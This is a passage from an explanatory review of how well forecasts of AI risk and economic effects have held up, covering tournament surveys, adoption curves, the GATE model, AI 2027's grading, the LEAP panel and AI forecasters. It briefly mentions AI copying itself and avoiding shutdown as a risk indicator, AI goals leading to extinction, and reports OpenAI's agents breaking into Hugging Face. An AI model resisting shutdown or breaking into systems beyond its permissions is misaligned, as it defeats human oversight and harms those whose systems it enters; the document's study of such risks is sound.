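| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Part of the gap could come from different views about when powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Superforecasters then raised their forecast of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two groups' forecasts fell from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement remained even when both groups assumed the same capability.

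According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so the experts' median may be higher than that of the field as a whole.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The participants who did this best gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% among experts overall. It is also unclear what the method rewards, because superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other and may have known what their colleagues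 would say.

A better test would be whether people who forecast well in the short run agree about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations between accuracy on questions resolved by 2025 and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI's benchmark scores and have a good record in geopolitics, but neither fact shows whether their lower risk estimates are right.

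The groups still disagreed after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. They support this by noting that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show which side was misled.

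In mid-2026, the LEAP panel made separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress. If progress is slow until 2030, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The definition of catastrophe is similar to the XPT's. Experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

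Knowing how capable AI will be in 2030 would change the median expert's forecast by a factor of five. The economists saw a much weaker link between AI progress and growth. In their written answers, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale could happen.

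The panel also forecast smaller disasters, and those forecasts should be scorable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If it happens, experts see a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Together, the experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

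Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a serious accident or attack, but in the XPT they were much less worried about the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. A disaster that killed 50 people would prove that AI can cause serious harm, but it would give us little evidence about the risk of one that killed 16 million times as many.

Forecasts of "catastrophe" can be hard to compare because they may define the word differently. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes under business as usual. The definition of catastrophic includes financial losses of $100 billion, so these figures are less alarming than they sound next to LEAP's 2% to 10% for the century. The risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined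 as if they were independent. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one happening would be 85%.

### Could early indicators settle the disagreement?

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' views closer. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing questions. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments and the public had started to pay attention to AI. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

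One of the best indicators was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

This sounds hopeless partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. A sceptic might go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found such abilities, while a concerned person stayed at 25%. The sceptic's estimate would be ten times as high, and the ratio between the two estimates would fall from 250 to 25, but the gap would shrink by only 0.9 percentage points. The sceptic's change of mind could still matter a lot for a decision that depends on whether the risk is above 1%.

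Better forecasts of AI's abilities would not have done much to settle the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Progress in many abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were also weak indicators. The groups differed over whether AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

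The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being.

The sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments would. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which demonstrated at least some of what worried the other side. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people whether the break-in changed their forecasts.

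### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, their essay in AI as Normal Technology, argues that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or her own track record. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases, and no theory predicts it the way physics predicts asteroid impacts. They say track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. In their example, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a forecaster who never goes below 1% is worse than one who knows the true probabilities.

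That number is so large because few of the questions in the example are about rare events. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happened, we would already have good reason to doubt her, because the chance of that would be only 5% if her numbers were right. So we can detect when forecasters exaggerate small risks. But someone who forecasts other rare events well may still forecast extinction by AI badly, and I don't see a convincing answer to this part of their argument.

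Another reason to doubt estimates of catastrophic risk is that they can depend on the answer format. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. A staff member there expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That is likely, but even a hundredfold effect would be as large as many of the disagreements described above.

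An official who calls a risk "negligible" is still guessing, and that guess is harder to check or compare with other estimates than a number would be. Asking for numbers also makes it possible to measure how much people would change their minds if something happened, as the survey about the novice trial did. And governments already have to plan for events with few precedents, such as the use of nuclear weapons in a war.

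How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. In the 2025 biology study, the median expert put the annual epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. If an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average. Even if the experts' estimates were ten times too high, it would save at least 85, which might justify screening if it is cheap.

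Banning the open release of AI models would burden many people much more, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government couldn't justify the ban to them with a guess. A ban might be sensible if the chance of an existential catastrophe is 20%, but it is much harder to defend if the chance is 0.12%. However, one of the sceptics in the institute's study thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high.

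## Which ways of modelling effects have predicted best?

Simple methods have the best records so far. When an outcome changes slowly, extending its past trend has been hard to beat, and AI models have predicted the results of economic experiments fairly well. The most detailed model of how AI could transform the economy has no record yet because nobody has properly tested its output against later events.

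A modeller can usually make a model fit past data by adjusting it enough. An out-of-sample test is harder to pass because it compares the model's predictions with outcomes the modeller could not have known. Few models of AI's effects have been tested this way.

### Extending the outcome's own trend

Extrapolating past trends requires only past values of the outcome. Individual XPT participants failed to beat this method, and the US government's job projections barely improved on it. It would also have predicted public concern about AI in 2025 almost correctly. It fails when something new changes the trend. FIRST's forecast of the number of recorded software flaws was about 7% off in 2025 but far too low in 2026, when many more people used AI to search for flaws.

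Trend extension also needs a reliable figure for the present, which some effects lack. The AI Futures Project extends a trend to forecast when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes these programmers twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He expects the gain to double every five months and the milestone to arrive when the gain reaches 1,900%, a 20-fold speed-up. That would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026.

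The table keeps his other assumptions and changes only the present speed-up.

| Present speed-up | Where the figure comes from | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | High end of METR's trial results | May 2029 |
| 2× | Kokotajlo's judgement | May 2028 |
| 4× | Anthropic employees' own estimates | September 2027 |

Changing only the starting value moves the date by 20 months, and both measured values are doubtful. METR thinks its own estimates are too low, while Anthropic's employees may overestimate their gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

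### Adoption curves

Adoption curves take in early figures on how many people or firms use a technology and predict how many will use it later. Besides the logistic curve, forecasters often use one that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969:

new adopters per year, as a share of eventual users = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual users who have already adopted. The constant p sets how readily people adopt on their own initiative, and q sets how strongly existing users influence everyone else. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which are about average for past consumer products, 3% of eventual users adopt per year at the start and 11% per year once half have adopted. If p is zero, the equation gives the logistic curve.

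Early figures reveal little about the ceiling of either curve, as real data on AI show. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and 9.7% in August 2025. The table shows logistic curves fitted through these two figures for three assumed ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | February 2024 | August 2026 | August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of firms | 4.7% | 13% | 19% |
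| 50% of firms | 4.6% | 15% | 41% |
| 100% of firms | 4.6% | 16% | 61% |

The three curves are almost the same in February 2024 and still close in August 2026, but by 2030 the highest is three times the lowest. An adoption curve can therefore be useful for a year or two even if its ceiling is badly wrong.

Adding a third data point doesn't solve the problem. The bureau's figure for February 2024 was 5.4%, which is above all of the curves. A logistic curve through all three figures levels off at just under 11%, barely above the latest value, so AI seems to have almost finished spreading. If the February figure had been 0.8 points lower, at 4.6%, the same calculation would have put the ceiling at 100%, and AI would seem to have only just started spreading.

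Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that when diffusion models estimate the ceiling on adoption from past data, the estimate tends to lie close to the number of users at the last observation. Forecasters can avoid this bias by setting the ceiling from other evidence, such as the share of firms with work that AI could do, but then the long-run forecast depends mostly on the ceiling they choose.

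The Census Bureau has since broadened its question about AI, so its newer figures don't extend the old series cleanly.

### GATE, a model of the whole economy

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model is an attempt to join AI development and the economy in a single simulation. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop with four steps:

1. The world invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research on better hardware and software.
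2. The investment raises effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
3. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of all work tasks, and companies can run more copies of it on tasks it can already do.
4. Output rises, which leaves more to invest.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time, with later years counting for less. The user sets the assumptions. An especially important one is the "FLOP gap", which is how much more compute AI needs for the hardest tasks than for easier ones. The larger the gap, the more gradual the automation.

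The other is how easily an abundance of some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. GATE represents this with a negative number, ρ. The more negative ρ is, the more the remaining human tasks limit output. As a simplified example, suppose AI does a fraction f of all tasks in unlimited quantities, while people do the rest as before. In the standard formula, the economy's total supply of labour then rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(1/ρ).

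| Share of tasks automated | Increase in labour supply if ρ = −0.65 (GATE's default) | If ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| 50% | 2.9× | 1.4× |
| 90% | 35× | 3.2× |

With GATE's default, automating half of all tasks almost triples the supply of labour, and if this happens within a few years, the economy grows extremely fast. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

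Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's results more moderate with three optional assumptions: developers capture only some of the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With all three included, predicted growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as in the best years of East Asia's boom economies, and it passes 30% around the point where AI can do everything. They conclude that explosive growth is more plausible than they had thought, though far from certain.

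This robustness is less informative than it looks, because all the versions assume that enough compute makes full automation possible, even if the investors in GATE doubt that AI will ever automate everything. Adding frictions therefore tests whether full automation would still raise growth in a less flexible economy, but not whether full automation will happen.

The closest thing to a test of GATE so far is a comparison with actual investment. Its default settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of global output. Allowing for investors' doubts and for benefits that developers don't capture reduces this to about 15% of output, still far more than the world invested. This would be a very large error if GATE were forecasting investment, but it calculates what a well-informed planner would do. Potlogea and Ho can therefore treat the gap as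 some evidence that the world invests too little, though they acknowledge that investors may know about obstacles that GATE leaves out. The comparison is a weak test because either the model or the investors could be wrong.

Critics say GATE leaves out the time firms need to adopt new technology and the robots that manual work would require, which probably makes the growth it predicts too fast. They also say it leaves out AI's contribution to research in other fields, which probably makes the predicted growth too slow. Potlogea and Ho mention these opposing errors as one reason to take the results seriously, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size.

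Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's forecasts. This distinction is easy to miss in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), which lists GATE's 30% in the same table as a European Central Bank estimate of 0.29%. GATE also leaves out wages, prices and interest rates, which economists could have compared with real data. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes calibrating the model with real-world data as further work.

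The task-based calculations of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel are much simpler than GATE, but their totals have not yet been tested out of sample either.

### Detailed scenarios

A scenario can combine trends, expert advice and judgements about politics that are hard to put into equations. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might develop from 2025, ending in superintelligence. They included many dated numbers that others can check. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive, but their median dates were later, so AGI arriving after 2027 wouldn't by itself prove them wrong.

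Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the project's own scenario with events. For each quantity, it estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, with 0.5 meaning half as fast.

| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
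| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Overall, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. To get that figure, the project averaged within categories such as compute and revenue, then across categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which mostly kept pace with the scenario.

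Errors in the original forecast also complicated the grading. The time horizon of AI agents was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the project's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, which contained a mistake. According to one of the graders, in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, progress in speeding up AI research looked especially slow mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. The project published all these details, so readers can average the scores differently, but it had to choose how to handle the complications after it knew the results.

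In August the project put the pace at 70–90% of what the scenario predicted. The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would have brought the country's AI projects together and made acquiring compute a high priority, but the project saw no sign that this had happened. A percentage of the predicted pace can't sensibly describe this kind of miss, because a wrong prediction about politics may never come true.

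By November, the project thought one important part of the scenario was happening early. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months later in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large by November.

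This is a bad result for the model if METR's estimate is right, but the estimate is imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues still changed their forecasts a lot. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down.

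The grades cover AI development more than its effects on society. Among the effects the project graded, revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, the leading company's valuation was a few months behind it, and public concern was furthest from it. The scenario therefore predicted customers' spending on AI better than the reactions of voters and governments, though the sample is very small.

Some scenarios have also predicted revenue better than others. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched AI revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year. According to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. If forecasters publish enough scenarios, some will be close on revenue by chance, so a fair test would include forgotten ones.

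The State of AI Report, an annual review, reduces this problem by grading all its predictions. Of 69 predictions for the years since 2018, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The predictions had no stated probabilities, so readers can't tell how good this record is. Getting 48% right would be impressive if each prediction had seemed to have a one-in-four chance, but poor if they had all seemed nearly certain.

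Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent organisations stress-test influential models and compare the models' predictions with events. So far, the GATE and *AI 2027* teams have done much of that work themselves.

### Expert panels and the dispute over LEAP

Expert panels are more flexible than any model because the organisers can ask about anything. Their unconditional forecasts have a short and mixed record. The median forecast in the XPT was much better than individual forecasts, but there is no good evidence that it beat trend extension.

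The LEAP panel has been too cautious on some questions about AI's abilities. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI helped to produce a machine-checked proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026 (Lin, *Intelligence as Infrastructure*). That was 14 years before the deadline, though a 60% forecast that comes true isn't a mistake. Murphy and colleagues also find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so an official who consulted only one expert could get a very different answer from one who used the median.

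Conditional forecasts, such as forecasts of the economy's size if AI advances rapidly, have no track record yet. They are harder to score because someone first has to decide whether the condition came true. A dispute about LEAP's first survey shows that this can be difficult.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario matched reality best. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance, although it hadn't asked directly how likely each scenario was.

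Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her average prediction for its share of the vote is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5%, or 39%. But the result she considers most likely is 5%, because she thinks rapid progress probably won't happen. She could reasonably give either answer, but only 39% is close to her probability, and even that depends on the panel mostly agreeing about what happened.

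The institute asked the question because no official statistic will record whether AI progress was "rapid", and the organisers can use the panel's later judgement to decide which forecasters to pay for accuracy. A member of the institute also defended treating the answers as the probability that a scenario would match reality best. After the criticism, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

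Critics also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, such as AI that could resolve most customer complaints. Respondents who expected almost no progress had no scenario to match their view. A co-author of the LEAP report, not speaking for the institute, replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The objection matters less now that AI has improved, but the exchange shows that respondents started from quite different views of the present.

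The dispute affects how much weight each scenario should get, but not forecasts of what would happen in a given scenario. LEAP's estimates of cybercrime losses under slow and rapid progress are therefore still usable, though combining them into one overall forecast requires proper probabilities for the scenarios.

A newer LEAP question avoids part of the problem by asking for an actual probability. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The question still concerns what the panel will say rather than AGI itself.

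The same survey repeated a question about how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Repeating a question shows how quickly a panel changes its mind but not whether it is right. Even in 2040, people may well disagree about which level AI has reached.

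### Measures of actual use

Data on who uses AI and what they use it for describe the present better than exposure scores do. But to predict AI's effects, a forecaster also has to know how that use will grow and what it will change. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure agrees somewhat with official job projections, but those projections are also forecasts, so the comparison doesn't test the measure against what actually happened to jobs.

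Revenue is a measure of use that forecasters can connect directly to AI's abilities. The AI Futures Project finds that a leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. This gives a simple rule for predicting an economic outcome from benchmark scores:

growth in revenue = 10^(rise in index / 15)

The rule is unlikely to work over short periods. The project put the best models at 161 points in August 2026, and Epoch AI's index had reached 174 by November. Under the rule, revenue would have grown more than sevenfold in those three months. But customers need time to test a new model, sign contracts and change how they work, and the rule includes no delay. The project recognises that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. It expects revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a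 year, although Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year for several years.

### AI as a forecaster

AI models can also make the forecasts. Testing them on past events is risky, because a model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) largely avoids this problem by using studies whose results became public only after the models' training data ended.

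Economists often register an experiment's design before they know its results. Vivalt gave registered designs to AI models without web access and asked them how large the effects would be. All but two of the studies were randomised experiments. The exceptions were a study of banning phones in schools and a study of restricting the purchase of sugary drinks with food benefits.

She measured effects in standard deviations (SD) so that results on different scales can be compared. On a test where people's scores have an SD of 15 points, for example, an effect of 0.1 SD is 1.5 points. The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) for 862 results from 21 papers released since May 2026.

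| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect in any study | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than that of the better simple rule. Its median error was 0.053 SD, or 0.8 points on the example test. Some of the remaining error came from chance variation in the experiments, which no forecaster could predict. Vivalt could estimate this variation for some of the studies, and when she subtracted it, GPT-6 Astra's advantage grew to 55%.

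The models' uncertainty estimates were also reasonably accurate. Their 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. Their estimates of large effects were slightly too extreme. When GPT-6 Astra forecast an effect 1 SD larger, the actual effect was on average 0.86 SD larger.

Most of the improvement between models came after GPT-5.1, and the newer models barely differ. The averages depend heavily on a few papers with large errors. The test included only questions that Vivalt could match to a published result, and 1,459 of the 14,103 original questions passed all her checks. This excluded questions about results that researchers never reported or reported in a different form.

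These experiments are also easier to predict than AI's effect on society. Each one changes one thing for one group of people and compares them with a similar group, whereas AI adoption changes many things at once and there is no second economy without AI to compare with. Many of the experiments had probably ended before the models made their forecasts, so the models had to predict unknown results but not future conditions. The models might still help with one step in a larger forecast. How much each use of AI saves is very uncertain. A model that could predict the results of workplace trials would reduce that uncertainty before anyone ran the trials, but not the uncertainty about how many firms will adopt AI.

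AI models have improved quickly at forecasting general questions about world events. A team of top human forecasters still beat a team of the best AI systems in each of four quarterly contests on Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one quarter the gap could have been chance. Vivalt cites 2026 work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI forecast geopolitical events better than people did. These results don't test whether AI can predict its own effects on jobs or growth.

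### What older technology forecasts got right

AI forecasts are recent, so only older technology forecasts have a long record. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). About 80% of those on computers and communications had come true in time, compared with less than half in the other fields. Kahn and Wiener correctly forecast home computers and pocket telephones, but they were wrong to expect artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

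Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to steady trends, since chips had long been getting more capable and cheaper. The same explanation would apply to benchmark scores today. Kahn and Wiener called their forecasts "very likely", which was about right for computing but much too confident in other fields.

This supports the idea that computing is unusually predictable, but it doesn't directly compare technology with social change, because most of the other forecasts were also about technology. The same book offers only isolated examples for social change. In one, Kahn and Wiener described a possible leisure-oriented society in which people would work about 1,100 hours a year. Americans still work about 1,800. Kahn and Wiener foresaw much of the computing but not what people would do with the higher productivity. One example proves little, particularly since they presented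 it as a possibility rather than a firm forecast.

### How the methods compare

The tests in the table cover different questions and periods, so they don't give a strict ranking.

| Method | Best test so far | Result | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the outcome's trend | 38 XPT questions; FIRST's forecasts of software flaws | Individual forecasters didn't beat it; good in 2025 but far too low in 2026 | One to three years |
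| Adoption curves | Older products; never tested out of sample here for AI | Estimated ceilings are too close to current use | One or two years, if the ceiling is uncertain |
| Exposure scores | Frey and Osborne's scores against US job growth, 2013–2018 | Added nothing detectable to an older classification of routine jobs | Five years |
| Task-based productivity calculations | Totals never tested out of sample | None yet | Ten years |
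| GATE | Never tested out of sample | None yet | Decades |
| Detailed scenarios | *AI 2027*, graded by the AI Futures Project | 65% of the predicted pace, later 70–90%; poor on public and political reactions | Up to 16 months |
| Expert panels, unconditional | 38 XPT questions | Median beat individuals, but not clearly trend extension | Up to three years |
| Expert panels, conditional on AI progress | Never tested out of sample | None yet; first checks use 2026 data | To 2030 and beyond |
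| Measures of actual use | Never tested out of sample as forecasts of effects | None yet | Mostly the present |
| AI forecasters | 862 experimental results collected by Vivalt | Squared error 39% below the better simple rule | Months after training data ended |
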